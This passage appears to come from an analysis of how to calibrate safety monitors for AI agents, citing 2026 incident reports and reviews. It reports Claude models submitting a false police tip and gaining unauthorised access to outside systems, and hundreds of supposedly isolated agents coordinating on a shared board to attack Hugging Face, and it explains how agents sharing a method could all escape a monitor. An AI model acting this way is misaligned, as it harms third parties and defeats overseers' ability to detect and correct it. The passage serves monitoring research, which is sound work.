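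Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of action that Claude models took on real websites and servers, including a case in which Claude submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), on July 18 Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the police 81 days later, on October 7. The police criticised what they called a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip.

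Anthropic considers the real-world impact of the cases it found minimal, and the police system had marked the tip as spam. For calibration, the delay in finding the tip matters more than the harm. Until someone found it, a log that counted every unflagged task as safe would have counted this one as safe too, and an adaptive threshold would have had no recorded error to adjust to.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. An automated search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them but omitted a set of transcripts that should have been included. Anthropic did not discover the fourth incident, from January, until August.

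Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first filter passed 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%, to Claude for review. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This is reassuring about obvious cases, but four out of four is weak evidence of a high detection rate. The four weren't an independent test, because Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the scan. Even if they had been, the true detection rate could be as low as 47% at 95% confidence.

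METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed Anthropic's internal assessment of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Examples left out of the public version of the report led them to judge Anthropic's monitoring weaker than the public evidence suggested. They call their review relatively lightweight and based it only on the company's internal report, so it offers an informed judgement rather than a measured detection rate. Still, the review shows that outsiders who rely on published examples may get too favourable an impression of a monitor.

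A different METR investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), raises a problem for calibration on whole tasks. It examined an incident in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on a shared message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The investigation did not study the statistics of monitoring, but its finding implies that separate trajectories need not be independent, even when the operator believes the agents can't communicate.

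Calibration tasks from agents working alone are also not exchangeable with later tasks from agents that share information. If the calibration agents copied one another, the high-confidence guarantees would fail as well. If a monitor catches 90% of unsafe trajectories and its misses are independent, 700 agents have practically no chance of all escaping detection, but all 700 may escape if they share a method that the monitor can't recognise. An operator who knows that agents can communicate could treat the whole group as one trajectory, but would then need many separate groups to set a threshold.
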